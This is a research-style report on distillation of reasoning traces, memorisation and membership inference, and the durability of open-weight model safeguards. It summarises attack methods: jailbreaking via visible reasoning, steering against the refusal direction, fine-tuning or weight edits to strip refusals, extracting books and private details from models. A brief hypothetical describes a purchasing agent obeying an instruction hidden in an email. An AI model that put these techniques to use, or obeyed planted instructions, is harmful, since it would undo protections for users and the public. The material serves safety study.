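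This is a very large improvement, and OpenAI has begun to add some of the new safeguards to the older model. The comparison changes both the model and the safeguards, so it does not show which helped more. The average success rate can also be low even when one method works well. Anthropic reported that one company had tried more than 12,000 different ways of requesting Claude's reasoning, and that almost all failed. The company then built a larger campaign on the few that had worked. Against such an opponent, the success rate of the best remaining method and how quickly the developer notices it matter more than the average.

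Developers therefore look for campaigns as well as individual requests. According to Webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026), OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week and shares signs of suspicious activity with other developers. Anthropic uses classifiers to look for extraction attempts and asks some suspicious users to prove their identity. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that the company's new methods have cut the amount of data that distillers collect by around 90 to 99 per cent. Unlike OpenAI's test results, this figure estimates the effect on real traffic, but it can include only the distillation that Anthropic detected.

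#### The answers are still for sale

The most obvious objection to hiding reasoning is that competitors can still distil the answers, which a developer can't hide without closing the product. In programming, the answer is often the valuable part, since it contains finished code that a student model can imitate and a computer can test. An agent's answer also includes a record of which tools it used and in what order. MiniMax's campaign, the largest in Anthropic's February report, aimed at coding and tool use. A competitor who uses a model just to grade a student model's work needs only a score.

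OpenAI's usage policies suggest it recognises that a model's other outputs remain useful for distillation even when its reasoning traces are hidden. The policies that took effect on 20 November forbid customers to extract protected reasoning, but they also forbid using OpenAI's models or their outputs to write training tasks, rank answers or select data for a competing model. These rules will deter law-abiding companies more than those that already use thousands of fake accounts.

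So hiding reasoning makes copying slower and more expensive but cannot prevent it. It is unclear how much slower. If reasoning traces were very important, the gap between closed and open-weight models should widen as companies that relied on them run out of new ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro's short lag doesn't settle this, because its developers could have collected their data before the new safeguards took effect. Later releases will be better evidence, though they will also depend on other factors, such as access to chips.

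Some researchers have looked for ways to show users a model's reasoning without helping competitors. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the probabilities from which a model draws its next token, so that its traces become poor training material but the model still performs well. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2025) rewrites the traces while trying to keep the information readers need. These methods could be a good compromise if they still work against competitors who know about them and adapt their training. But deliberately altering a trace gives readers another reason to question how well it matches what the model did.

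The US agencies recommend a harsher version, in which developers subtly change their responses to suspected distillers to make the data less useful. An honest customer suspected by mistake would get worse answers without knowing it. With an outright refusal, the customer would at least know that something had gone wrong.

### What users can no longer check

Hiding the reasoning also harms customers who have no interest in distillation. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, argues that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need them to trace what an agent did. O'Shei acknowledges that the reasoning isn't always reliable, but says it often gives the first sign that an agent has stopped following its instructions. If nobody can see it, the agent may do more damage before someone stops it.

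The Hugging Face investigation supports this argument, since the agents' reasoning revealed a motive that was not clear from their actions alone. Suppose a company's purchasing agent orders 4,000 office chairs instead of 40. The record of its actions will show the order, but its reasoning might show whether it misread a spreadsheet, followed an instruction hidden in a supplier's email, or invented a reason to spend the rest of the budget. Each would need a different fix. A summary of the reasoning might include the relevant detail, but the customer can't check it without the original reasoning.

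The developer can still read the full trace and use it to monitor the agent. When the agent fails, customers therefore depend on the developer to explain why, and supporters of open weights object to this dependence. A hospital or bank that considers such records essential can run an open-weight model and keep every trace, but it has to accept a somewhat less capable model.

The new protections also affect programmers who never wanted to read the traces. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the company's newest models accept their earlier encrypted reasoning only if the preceding conversation is unchanged. Many programs change it, for instance by replacing the oldest messages with a short summary when a long task approaches the model's length limit. These programs now get an error unless the programmer uses one of Anthropic's approved methods or lets the model continue without its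 earlier reasoning. OpenAI's interface instead discards the reasoning automatically. The model must then redo the reasoning, which takes more time and tokens and can make the answer worse.

Anthropic says its classifiers wrongly block fewer than 0.1 per cent of legitimate requests, but it charges for blocked requests too. On a service with millions of requests a day, that rate could still mean thousands of wrongly blocked requests. According to the report on its results, OpenAI gave no corresponding figure.

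A developer could reduce the loss by giving customers the full traces when they need to investigate a failure, much as OpenAI did for Wijk and colleagues. One failed run produces little text, while the campaigns collected millions of exchanges. But a company with thousands of fake accounts could report thousands of failures, so the developer would have to verify who was asking. That would be easy for hospitals and banks but harder for a programmer with a new account.

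## What do the internals reveal about the training data?

A model's weights can contain pieces of the text it was trained on, so anyone who downloads them may also receive parts of somebody's novel or medical letters. Researchers say a model has *memorised* a passage if someone can recover the passage from it, and they call getting the model to output the passage *extraction*. In *membership inference*, someone who already has a record tries to find out whether it was in the training data. This reveals less than extraction, but it can still do harm. If a clinic trained a model only on the records of its HIV patients, anyone who learned that a neighbour's record was in the data would also learn that the neighbour has HIV.

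### The chance of reproducing a passage

Suppose a hospital letter in the training data contains the words "The patient in bed nine is Anna Weber from Linz". Someone prompts the model with the first six words. The model gives the next four tokens, "Anna", "Weber", "from" and "Linz", probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.5, each calculated as if the earlier ones had already come out right. The chance that it completes the sentence exactly is the product:

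0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.342

The model would therefore reveal her name and town about once in three attempts. The product shrinks quickly as passages get longer. A fifty-token passage has a probability of 0.5 per cent if each token has a probability of 0.9, and less than one in a quadrillion if each has a probability of 0.5. A long passage with a noticeable probability is therefore good evidence that the model memorised it.

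Someone who can see token probabilities gets this number by running the passage through the model once, while someone who sees only answers has to query the model repeatedly and count the successes. If the true chance is 0.5 per cent, 200 attempts will all fail about 37 per cent of the time, and an estimate with a margin of error of roughly a tenth of its value takes about 20,000 attempts. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) describes a method that estimates the probabilities from sampled text, and names this repeated sampling as the method's main limitation.

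An interface that returns the probability of any text the user supplies is enough for the calculation, without access to the weights, but many closed models don't offer one.

### Whole books

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) applied this calculation to 200 books and 14 models. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that Meta used to train its Llama models. The researchers moved a window of 100 tokens through each book, ten characters at a time. They used the first 50 tokens of each window as a prompt and calculated the chance that the model would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as extracted if that chance was at least 0.1 per cent.

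To check that this threshold didn't pick up lucky guesses, they tested Llama models on books published after the training data ended. In one novel, no passage reached even 10⁻¹³ per cent, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations.

Llama 3.1 70B memorised about 0.6 per cent of randomly chosen passages from Books3. This average hides large differences between books, but companies defending copyright lawsuits use such averages to argue that memorisation is a rare bug. The table shows how much of each of two books falls within passages that a model would reproduce with at least the stated probability.

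| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Most of the 200 books were closer to *Sandman Slim*, whose author, Richard Kadrey, was suing Meta. *Harry Potter* was an extreme case. Given the book's first few words and some help at the ends of chapters, Llama 3.1 70B produced a nearly exact copy of the whole book.

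A low extraction rate does not prove that a model has memorised little of a book. Llama 3.1 70B reproduced about 12.5 per cent of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* with 50-token prompts, but nearly 80 per cent with 800-token prompts. Exact matching also misses passages with a word or two changed. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) found that OLMo 2 32B could reproduce 1.42 per cent of Wikipedia passages exactly, but 2.57 per cent if small differences were allowed.

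Memorised text can be extracted from a model even when its weights are private. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover books from four closed models in August and September 2025, without access to token probabilities. They recovered 95.8 per cent of the same *Harry Potter* book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 per cent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 per cent from Grok 3 and 4.0 per cent from GPT-4.1. They had to get around the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1, but not those of Gemini and Grok. Most of their attempts on eleven copyrighted books recovered no more than 10 per cent of the book. They used different settings for each model, so the figures cannot be used to rank the models.

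Results from answers alone are also harder to interpret. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so the 4 per cent might mean that it had memorised little of the book, or that it had memorised much of it but refused to reproduce the rest. Token probabilities for the rest of the book would help to distinguish these explanations, as would fine-tuning. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that fine-tuning restored word-for-word recall of copyrighted books in large commercial models that refuse to reproduce long excerpts when asked directly.

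### Do the weights reveal more than the outputs?

The weights provide more than token probabilities, but researchers disagree about whether the additional information helps with membership inference. The dispute concerns the *loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability a language model gives a text. A low loss means the model gives the text a high probability, perhaps because the text was in its training data.

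Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, proved that the best possible test needs nothing from the model except the loss. They assumed that training is partly random and produces a set of weights *w* with probability

P(*w*) ∝ exp(−(1/*T*) · Σᵢ *m*ᵢ · ℓ(*w*, *z*ᵢ))

Here ℓ(*w*, *z*ᵢ) is the loss on record *z*ᵢ, *m*ᵢ is 1 if the record was in the training data and 0 if it was not, and *T* controls how random the training is. To test record *z*₁, one compares how likely these weights would be with and without it. The other records contribute the same terms to both sides, so those terms cancel. For a given set of other records, this leaves

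P(*z*₁ was in the data) = σ((τ − ℓ(*w*, *z*₁))/*T* + log(λ/(1 − λ)))

where σ(*u*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), λ is the share of candidate records that were in the data, and τ is roughly the record's usual loss in models that never saw it. Suppose that *T* is 1, half the candidates were in the data, and models that haven't seen a certain letter usually have a loss of 3 on it. If this model's loss is 1, the probability that it saw the letter is σ(2), or 88 per cent. If its loss is also 3, the probability stays at 50 per cent. The weights matter only through the loss, so inspecting them any further would be pointless.

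Sablayrolles and colleagues call access to a model's loss black-box access, but a chatbot that shows only text does not provide it. The tester also needs to estimate τ, usually by training or finding similar models.

Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, accept the algebra but reject the first formula, which makes the probability of the weights depend on the training loss alone. That formula would be reasonable if developers trained with ever smaller steps and added carefully designed noise. In practice they use stochastic gradient descent, which takes sizeable steps, calculates each from a random batch of examples, and stops after a limited number. The final weights therefore also depend on the gradients and on how sharply the loss curves around the solution. Suri and colleagues derive a different best test, which keeps the loss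 but adds terms that can't be calculated from the loss alone. These terms measure how far the record would pull the weights and whether it pulls in the same direction as the other data.

Their proof also relies on assumptions, such as that removing one record does not change the shape of the loss around the solution. It gives good reason to doubt that the 2019 result applies to ordinary training, but it does not show how much access to the weights adds, which Suri and colleagues say is unclear.

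They compared their test with LiRA, a strong loss-based attack that uses many similar models for comparison. Each score is how often a test ranks a training record above an unseen one, so guessing would score 0.5. On a small network that classified purchases, the new test scored 0.703 and LiRA 0.644. On handwritten digits, LiRA scored higher, at 0.568 to 0.542. The new test also relies on knowing every other training record and does much worse without that knowledge, so it is more useful to a developer's auditor than to a thief. The exact version is also computationally demanding because it uses a table with one entry for every pair of weights, which would be about 5 × 10²¹ entries for Llama 3.1 70B.

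*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) cites the 2019 result as one reason to study only black-box attacks. Its other reason, that attackers seldom have the weights, does not apply to open-weight models.

#### Tests on language models

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models, with up to a billion weights each, to test LiRA on language models. Under normal training conditions, the attack's AUC never reached 0.7.

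Reported scores are much higher for methods that use the internals. *AttenMIA* (Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2026) used attention, the part of a model that determines how much each token draws on the others, and scored up to 0.997 on WikiMIA, a set of Wikipedia passages. *G-Drift MIA* (Ranjan, Grover and colleagues, 2026) changed the weights slightly to make a record less likely, measured how much the activations moved, and scored between 0.90 and 1.00.

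Both results should be treated with caution. WikiMIA separates seen from unseen passages by date, so a test can succeed by recognising newer topics. Ranjan and colleagues first fine-tuned their models on the records they wanted to detect, and used false answers or facts about later events as the unseen records, so their method may partly have detected which statements were false or new. On a different benchmark, Zaree and colleagues scored 0.73 to 0.74 for Wikipedia text, where the best output-based methods scored at most 0.64, and 0.66 to 0.71 for general web pages, where those methods scored at most 0.55. This is more convincing evidence that the internals add information, though their classifier had the advantage of learning from labelled examples.

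Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) avoided these problems in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* by randomly choosing which documents a model would see. They repeated the last pretraining stage of OLMo 2 1B, an open-source model, and included one document at random from each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents. They could then compare the new model with the original, which had otherwise received the same data in the same order.

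Even with this ideal comparison, a test based on token probabilities scored only 0.767 for documents that appeared once in the training data. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of documents outside the training data, it caught 3.8 per cent of those in it. If one candidate in 500 had been in the data, more than 99 per cent of the flagged documents would be false alarms. Without a second model for comparison, the tests scored between 0.52 and 0.57.

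Collections were much easier to detect. Thirteen matched pairs gave an 80 per cent chance of detecting that the model had trained on the group. A publisher with hundreds of articles is therefore in a better position than the author of one, but it needs similar articles that the model certainly hasn't seen. Training also raised the probability the model gave to scientific papers it hadn't seen, because it had seen others like them, and this effect was larger than the effect of seeing the paper itself. Banaei and colleagues did not test gradients or activations. A similar experiment that did would be the best way to find out how much they add in a language model.

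### The same test in different hands

A publisher can run a novel through a model to see whether it memorised the text, and a privacy regulator can do the same with a hospital's letters. Someone seeking private records can use the same calculation to test guesses. A person who knows that Anna Weber was in bed nine but not where she lives could compare the probabilities the model assigns to "Linz", "Graz" and every other town. Sablayrolles and colleagues mention earlier research that estimated a secret this way, by comparing sentences containing different social security numbers.

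Membership tests also help a thief pick out real patient records from the many plausible but fictional ones a model can produce. Zaree and colleagues extracted training data more successfully than earlier methods did by using their attention-based test to identify genuine training text. Limiting an interface to membership tests would therefore not make it safe for everyone.

An auditor with outside-the-box access can check more simply whether a text was in the training data, by searching the data. But the search won't show whether the model memorised the text, and a failed membership test doesn't rule out memorisation either. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily they could detect that a text was in the training data and how easily they could extract it from the model.

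These measurements could matter a great deal in court. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 per infringed work. In two early American cases, according to Ahmed and colleagues, the judges noted that the authors who sued had presented no compelling evidence that the models could reproduce their books. Cooper and colleagues argue that a model that has memorised a book may be a copy of it, in which case publishing the weights would distribute copies. The law could then treat an open-weight model more harshly than a closed one that had memorised just as much, and they see no good policy reason for that difference.

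### Reducing the risk during training

Refusals and output filters do not remove memorised text from the weights. The further training that turns a model into a chatbot apparently does not remove it either, since it left 89 per cent of the average effect that Banaei and colleagues had measured. Protection that works at every level of access has to come from how the developer prepares the data and trains the model.

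Removing duplicates is the simplest measure. In the OLMo experiment, the share of documents the test detected rose from 6 per cent after one copy to 14 per cent after two, 41 per cent after four and 79 per cent after eight. These figures are rough, with about 100 pairs at each level for the repeated documents. Hayes and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained one model for one pass over a full dataset and another for two passes over half of it. LiRA scored 0.620 on the one-pass model and 0.744 on the two-pass model.

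But deleting duplicate files leaves quotations inside other documents. Cooper and colleagues found that Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books, could still reproduce lines from the Bible and a Barack Obama speech quoted in one of the test books. Removing duplicates also barely affected the scores of Zaree and colleagues' attention-based test.

Developers can also use standard techniques against overfitting, which is when a model fits its training examples too closely. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that these techniques removed much of LiRA's apparent advantage without reducing accuracy. They are not guaranteed to protect against a better attack.

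*Differential privacy* does give one. It requires training to be random enough that adding or removing any one record hardly changes the probability of any resulting set of weights:

log(P(*w* | with the record) / P(*w* | without it)) < ε

Developers usually make training differentially private by adding noise to the gradients. Sablayrolles and colleagues show that nobody can then be more than λ + ε/4 sure that a particular record was in the training data, where λ is the proportion of candidate records that were in it and ε is the privacy parameter, with lower values giving stronger privacy. If λ is one half and ε is 0.4, even someone with all the weights and every other training record can be at most 60 per cent sure.

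The guarantee covers one record at a time, so it weakens if the same letter appears in several. With ten copies, the limit in the formula becomes 10ε, so developers who use differential privacy still need to remove duplicates. The noise also generally makes the model less accurate. A hospital that wants to publish a model trained on patients' letters may accept the lost accuracy, but a company competing to build the most capable model has much less reason to.

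## Do safeguards hold when users have the internals?

Differential privacy protects patients' letters wherever a model's weights end up. Safeguards against harmful help are usually less durable. Some are separate programs that the developer runs alongside the model, and people who download the weights don't get them. Others are behaviors that the developer trained into the model, such as refusing to help with weapons. These come with the download, but the user can change them.

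### Safeguards around a model and inside it

Suppose someone asks a hosted chatbot how to make a dangerous virus spread more easily. A filter may block the question before it reaches the model. If the question gets through, the model may refuse to answer. Another filter may block a harmful answer before the user sees it, and after several attempts the developer may close the account.

Each layer of safeguards only has to stop what the others miss. If the filters miss one harmful question in ten and the model answers one in twenty of those, only one question in 200 gets a harmful answer. This assumes that the two failures are independent, which is optimistic, since wording that gets past a filter may also get past the model's refusals. Someone who runs the downloaded weights at home faces only the refusals, and the developer can't see failed attempts or close the user's account. If each attempt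 has an independent one-in-twenty chance of success, the chance that at least one of twenty succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent.

A company that hosts an open-weight model for customers can add its own filters, but someone who runs the model privately can leave filters out. The model's developer therefore has to rely on what it trained into the weights or kept out of them.

Filters also work better when attackers know little about them. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who can fine-tune a model or examine its filters may find weaknesses that would help an attacker if the information leaked.

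### How the internals help an attacker

An attacker who can only send queries has to guess how to reword a refused request. *Gradients* make this search more efficient because they show which changes make a refusal less likely. Like auditors, attackers can also search for prompts on an open model and then try them on a closed one.

A visible *reasoning trace* can also guide the search. According to SecurityWeek's *UAE’s K2 Think AI Jailbroken Through Its Own Transparency Features*, researchers at the security company Adversa got past the safeguards of K2 Think, a reasoning model from the United Arab Emirates, in September 2025. They succeeded because the model's visible reasoning revealed the safety rules behind its refusals. Adversa did not claim that the approach would work on other models.

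*Activation steering* lets an attacker change how a model processes a prompt without changing the prompt. Researchers have found that refusal depends largely on one direction in the model's activations, so pushing the activations the opposite way makes the model refuse less often.

Fine-tuning is usually the most effective of these methods. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models. It scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more specific and convincing help. It counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90 per cent of its score on a general test of ability, because a model that complies with harmful requests but has lost its knowledge is of little use to an attacker.

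Every model scored above 0.74 after at least one of the attacks. Fine-tuning all the weights on harmful examples produced an average score of 0.82. Changing the models' internal representations while they ran had a milder effect, at least on models with seven or eight billion weights. Larger size did not protect the models. In a smaller experiment, fine-tuning raised the score of Llama 3 70B to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version.

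Fine-tuning on harmless examples also raised the scores, though by less. A hospital that trains a model on its discharge letters may therefore weaken the model's refusals by accident.

Fine-tuning can undo refusals with so little training because the model already learned a lot of harmful information from its original training data. Safety training mostly teaches the model not to share that information, so fine-tuning can get it to answer again without teaching it the information.

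### When harmless steering weakens refusals

Companies can use steering to make a model more helpful or to control the format of its answers. *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) examined whether this affects safety. The researchers steered three open-weight models, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B, in two ways that a company might reasonably choose. One reduced refusals of harmless requests, and the other made the models more likely to answer in JSON, a format that other software can read. They derived both steering vectors from harmless examples only.

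The steering worked as intended. It cut Gemma's refusal rate on harmless requests from 18 to 1 per cent and raised the share of Llama 2's answers in valid JSON from 61 to 74 per cent. But when Xiong and colleagues gave the models 400 harmful requests, steering against refusals raised the share that Llama 3 answered harmfully from 2 to 38.5 per cent, and steering towards JSON raised Llama 2's share from 0 to 11.5 per cent.

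The Llama 3 result is less surprising than it looks, because the steering was meant to suppress refusals and could not distinguish harmless requests from harmful ones. It also had little benefit to offset the risk, since Llama 3 had refused only 2 per cent of harmless requests to begin with. The JSON result is more worrying for developers, because few would think to repeat their safety tests after changing the answer format.

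The researchers also ran three automated attacks that reword a harmful request until the model complies. The attacker only sends queries and does not control the steering. The table shows how often each attack succeeded against Llama 2.

| Attack | Harmful requests tried | No steering | JSON steering | Steering against refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 77% | 88.75% | 95% |
| B | 50 | 20% | 26% | 34% |
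| C | 50 | 10% | 14% | 20% |

Steering helped the attacker every time, but some of the differences were small. With 50 requests, an increase from 10 to 14 per cent means two more successes.

#### Why a small push matters

The probability of an answer *y* to a prompt *x* is the product of two parts:

P(*y* | *x*) = P(first few tokens | *x*) × P(the rest | *x*, first few tokens)

A model usually continues an answer the way it began, so an opening apology tends to lead to a refusal. Much of a model's safety training seems to affect only this opening. Suppose a model can begin in just two ways, with a refusal (logit 4) or with a helpful phrase (logit 0). Under softmax, it refuses 98 per cent of the time. If steering reduces the gap between the logits from 4 to 0.5, it refuses only 62 per cent of the time. Xiong and colleagues found that steering changed the token probabilities most at the very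 beginning of the answer.

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) adjusted the activations of six models, with between 3 and 32 billion weights, to steer them towards traits such as openness, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. They then measured how many of 100 harmful requests succeeded. Without any attack, steering usually changed the success rate by less than 15 percentage points. Combined with simple attacks that used fixed wording, it raised the rate by up to 57 points or lowered it by up to 50.

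It was hard to guess from the trait whether steering would make a model easier or harder to attack. Steering towards sycophancy generally made models easier to attack, as one might expect, but steering towards opposition to LGBTQ rights made them refuse more, even when the request was harmless. The overlap between the steering vector and the refusal direction was a much better predictor. In five of the six models, it accounted for at least 85 per cent of the variation in how steering affected one of the attacks.

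An obvious repair is to subtract the overlapping part from the steering vector before using it. Li and colleagues tried this, but for most models it reduced the average effect on safety by only about 15 to 25 per cent. Refusal probably depends on more than one direction, and later layers may also recreate what the repair removed. Xiong and colleagues had some early success by instead including harmful requests among the examples used to build the vector.

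#### What this means for a company that sells steering

These results matter even to a company that never releases its weights. The attackers in both studies needed no access to the internals, because the company's own steering had weakened the model. If customers can choose the steering, a criminal can choose the setting that weakens refusals most.

Xiong and colleagues recommend that companies test each steered version of a model before release, as they would test a software patch. This is manageable for one fixed setting but soon becomes impractical when customers can choose from many. With 20 traits and six strengths for each, there are 120 single settings and 6,840 ways to combine two traits. The company could limit customers to combinations it has tested. It can also keep its filters and account checks running. Neither experiment included these safeguards, so the success rates above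 probably overstate the danger on a well-run service.

### Do the weights help more than a clever prompt?

Supporters of open weights can point out that people also defeat closed models with queries alone, so the debate should focus on marginal risk, meaning the risk that releasing the weights adds. The 77 per cent success rate against unsteered Llama 2 supports their argument, since that attacker saw only the model's answers. Researchers have to compare attackers with and without access to the internals on the same model to find out how much that access adds.

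In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026), Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 13 per cent of one set of harmful requests without any attack. An attack that only added text raised this to 20 per cent, and a simple edit to the weights, which required no training, raised it to 85 per cent.

However, the comparison was uneven. The researchers tried 96 versions of the edit and counted a success if any of them worked on a given request, but they tried only one version of the text attack, which was deliberately simple. The three automated attacks on Llama 2 had success rates between 10 and 77 per cent, so a more skilful text attack on Llama 3.1 might have closed much of the gap.

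Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found that steering was only slightly better than ordinary prompting at making Llama 3.1 8B show undesirable traits such as deception and manipulation. Steering scored 71.3 out of 100 for how strongly the traits appeared, and prompting scored 69.4. Across all the behaviours tested, steering also made the answers much less coherent, with an average score of 49.3 compared with about 88 for prompting. But steering was far better than prompting at producing some traits, such as hallucination, and the study measured the model's character and did not test whether it would help with a dangerous request.

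These experiments all used small models without filters or account checks. An attacker on a hosted service has to get past those as well, while one with the weights can retry for free and in private. Having the weights therefore probably helps an attacker more when the alternative is a well-defended service than it did in these experiments. The weights also help an expert at writing prompts less than they help a beginner who downloads a version that someone else has already altered.

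### Training refusals to survive tampering

Some researchers have tried to make refusals so durable that developers could publish the weights safely. One of the best-known methods is TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance. During training, the developer repeatedly simulates an attack on the current weights *w*, measures how unsafe the attacked model is, and adjusts the original weights to make the attack less effective:

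*L*(*w*) = average over simulated attacks *A* of *L*_safety(*A*(*w*))

Ordinary safety training minimises *L*_safety(*w*), the harm from the model as released, whereas TAR minimises the harm from the model after somebody has tampered with it. A separate term in TAR's training loss preserves general ability.

A method called SEAM tries to make tampering backfire. It trains the model so that the gradient for harmful tasks, *g*_harm, points the opposite way from the gradient for ordinary tasks, *g*_ordinary. When an attacker takes a small training step of size η towards harmful behaviour, the error on ordinary tasks changes by about

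−η · (*g*_harm · *g*_ordinary)

If the two gradients point in opposite directions, their product is negative, and training the model to be harmful raises its error on ordinary tasks. An attacker who keeps training it this way ends up with a model that can't do much.

Kuo and colleagues tested both methods on Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the share of requests in the same set that received a harmful answer.

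| Version of the model | No attack | Added text | Edited weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 13% | 20% | 85% |
| SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% |
| TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% |

SEAM barely helped against the edit, because its defence relies on the attacker using gradients and the edit does not need them. The harmful knowledge was still in the model, and the attacker only had to stop it from refusing. In a fairer comparison, where the researchers picked a single version of the edit in advance by testing on other requests, the edit still succeeded 58 per cent of the time, against 6 per cent for the added text.

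TAR did much better. A single edit chosen in advance succeeded 6 per cent of the time, less often than the added text did. But on a different set of requests, the TAR model gave harmful answers 29 per cent of the time without any attack, compared with 7 per cent for the ordinary model. Kuo and colleagues also developed an addition to these defences that trains the model against such edits. It lowered the success rates of the edit and the text attack by 10 to 20 per cent.

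Fine-tuning is a harder test. Hossain and colleagues found that TAR reduced the worst harmfulness score for Llama 3 8B by 0.12, to roughly 0.76. It also cut the model's accuracy on a demanding general test from about 45 to 18 per cent, partly because the model stopped giving answers in the requested format. Few people would want to use a model with such a large loss of accuracy, whether or not they meant harm.

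Hossain and colleagues also tested seven defences on three models each, and none withstood full-strength attacks without making the model much less capable. Some worked against a weaker attack that used only 64 training steps and mostly harmless data. A method called Booster, once tuned for this attack, reduced Qwen3 8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Such defences could therefore prevent accidental damage or deter a careless attacker, but a determined one can keep training. Hossain and colleagues note that developers of these defences often report resistance to thousands of training steps, while outside testers usually break them within several hundred.

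### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

If a model never learned something, an attacker can't recover it just by removing a refusal. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that models acquire most of their knowledge in initial training and that this knowledge is hard to remove afterwards. Developers may therefore do better to filter the training data.

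O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested data filtering by training several language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They listed terms associated with dangerous biology, and their strict filter removed every document containing at least two of them, about 8 per cent of the main training set. A milder version used a small language model to keep some of the harmless documents that the strict filter would have removed from the last stage of training. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed to train the model.

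Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the dangerous topics without noticeably hurting their performance on unrelated tests. The models did no better than chance on questions where they could not compare possible answers. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, which O'Brien and colleagues estimate is more than ten times what earlier defences withstood. Training on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid the post-training defences used for comparison.

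#### Where filtering failed

The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave them a scientific abstract, the models answered questions about it well. This is a serious weakness in an AI agent that can search the web, though a person who can find the information online may not need the model to repeat it. A second defence, which disrupts the model's processing of dangerous subjects, helped here, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and information in the prompt.

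Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. To explain a laboratory technique, a model needs precise facts that come from relatively few documents, but it can insult someone without any rare facts. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is why other researchers who filtered out toxic text did not get similarly durable results.

The models in the experiment were also small and less capable than other open models of the same size. The tests were multiple-choice questions about harmless knowledge related to dangerous work, so they can't show whether a filtered model would fail to help someone in a laboratory.

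#### The cost of putting the knowledge back

Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning costs little in computing. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one of these runs would cost about $50. An attacker would also need suitable text and the skill to use it. O'Brien and colleagues think the text could be the main obstacle, because the dataset and tests they relied on had cost over $200,000 to make. That cost might stop an amateur, but a government laboratory may already have the material.

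Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, studied a case where the data is much easier to get. Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words, and biologists use them to predict how mutations affect proteins. The makers of two biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, left data on many viruses out of training as a precaution. Maiwald and colleagues trained models of five sizes, the largest with 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the training data.

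Filtering the training data made the models worse at predicting viral proteins, especially the larger models, and hardly affected their predictions for other proteins. But further training on the removed sequences restored the lost performance in every case tested. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one high-end chip and cost $47 to $79. The cost rose with model size, so filtering might delay attackers more on a much larger model, but the cost would have to be far higher to matter to anyone with a research budget.

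#### A dispute about what filtering achieves

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, question whether the missing knowledge is even the reason filtered models are slow to retrain. Two sets of weights can give identical answers but learn at different speeds. Take a tiny model whose output is the product of two weights, *a* and *b*. The pairs (2, 3) and (6, 1) both give 6. The gradient of the product with respect to each weight is the other weight, so a small step of size η along the gradient raises the output by about

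η · (*a*² + *b*²)

This is 13η for the first pair and 37η for the second. The second version learns almost three times as fast at first, though nobody could tell the two apart by their answers.

Rosati and colleagues rescaled some of the weights of the *Deep Ignorance* models without changing their answers, then retrained the models on biology questions for 293 steps. Without rescaling, the unfiltered model reached 68.9 per cent accuracy on the training questions and the filtered model reached 58.5 per cent. After rescaling, the filtered model reached 69.3 per cent. A different rescaling made the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the original filtered one. The researchers conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance once an attacker takes rescaling into account.

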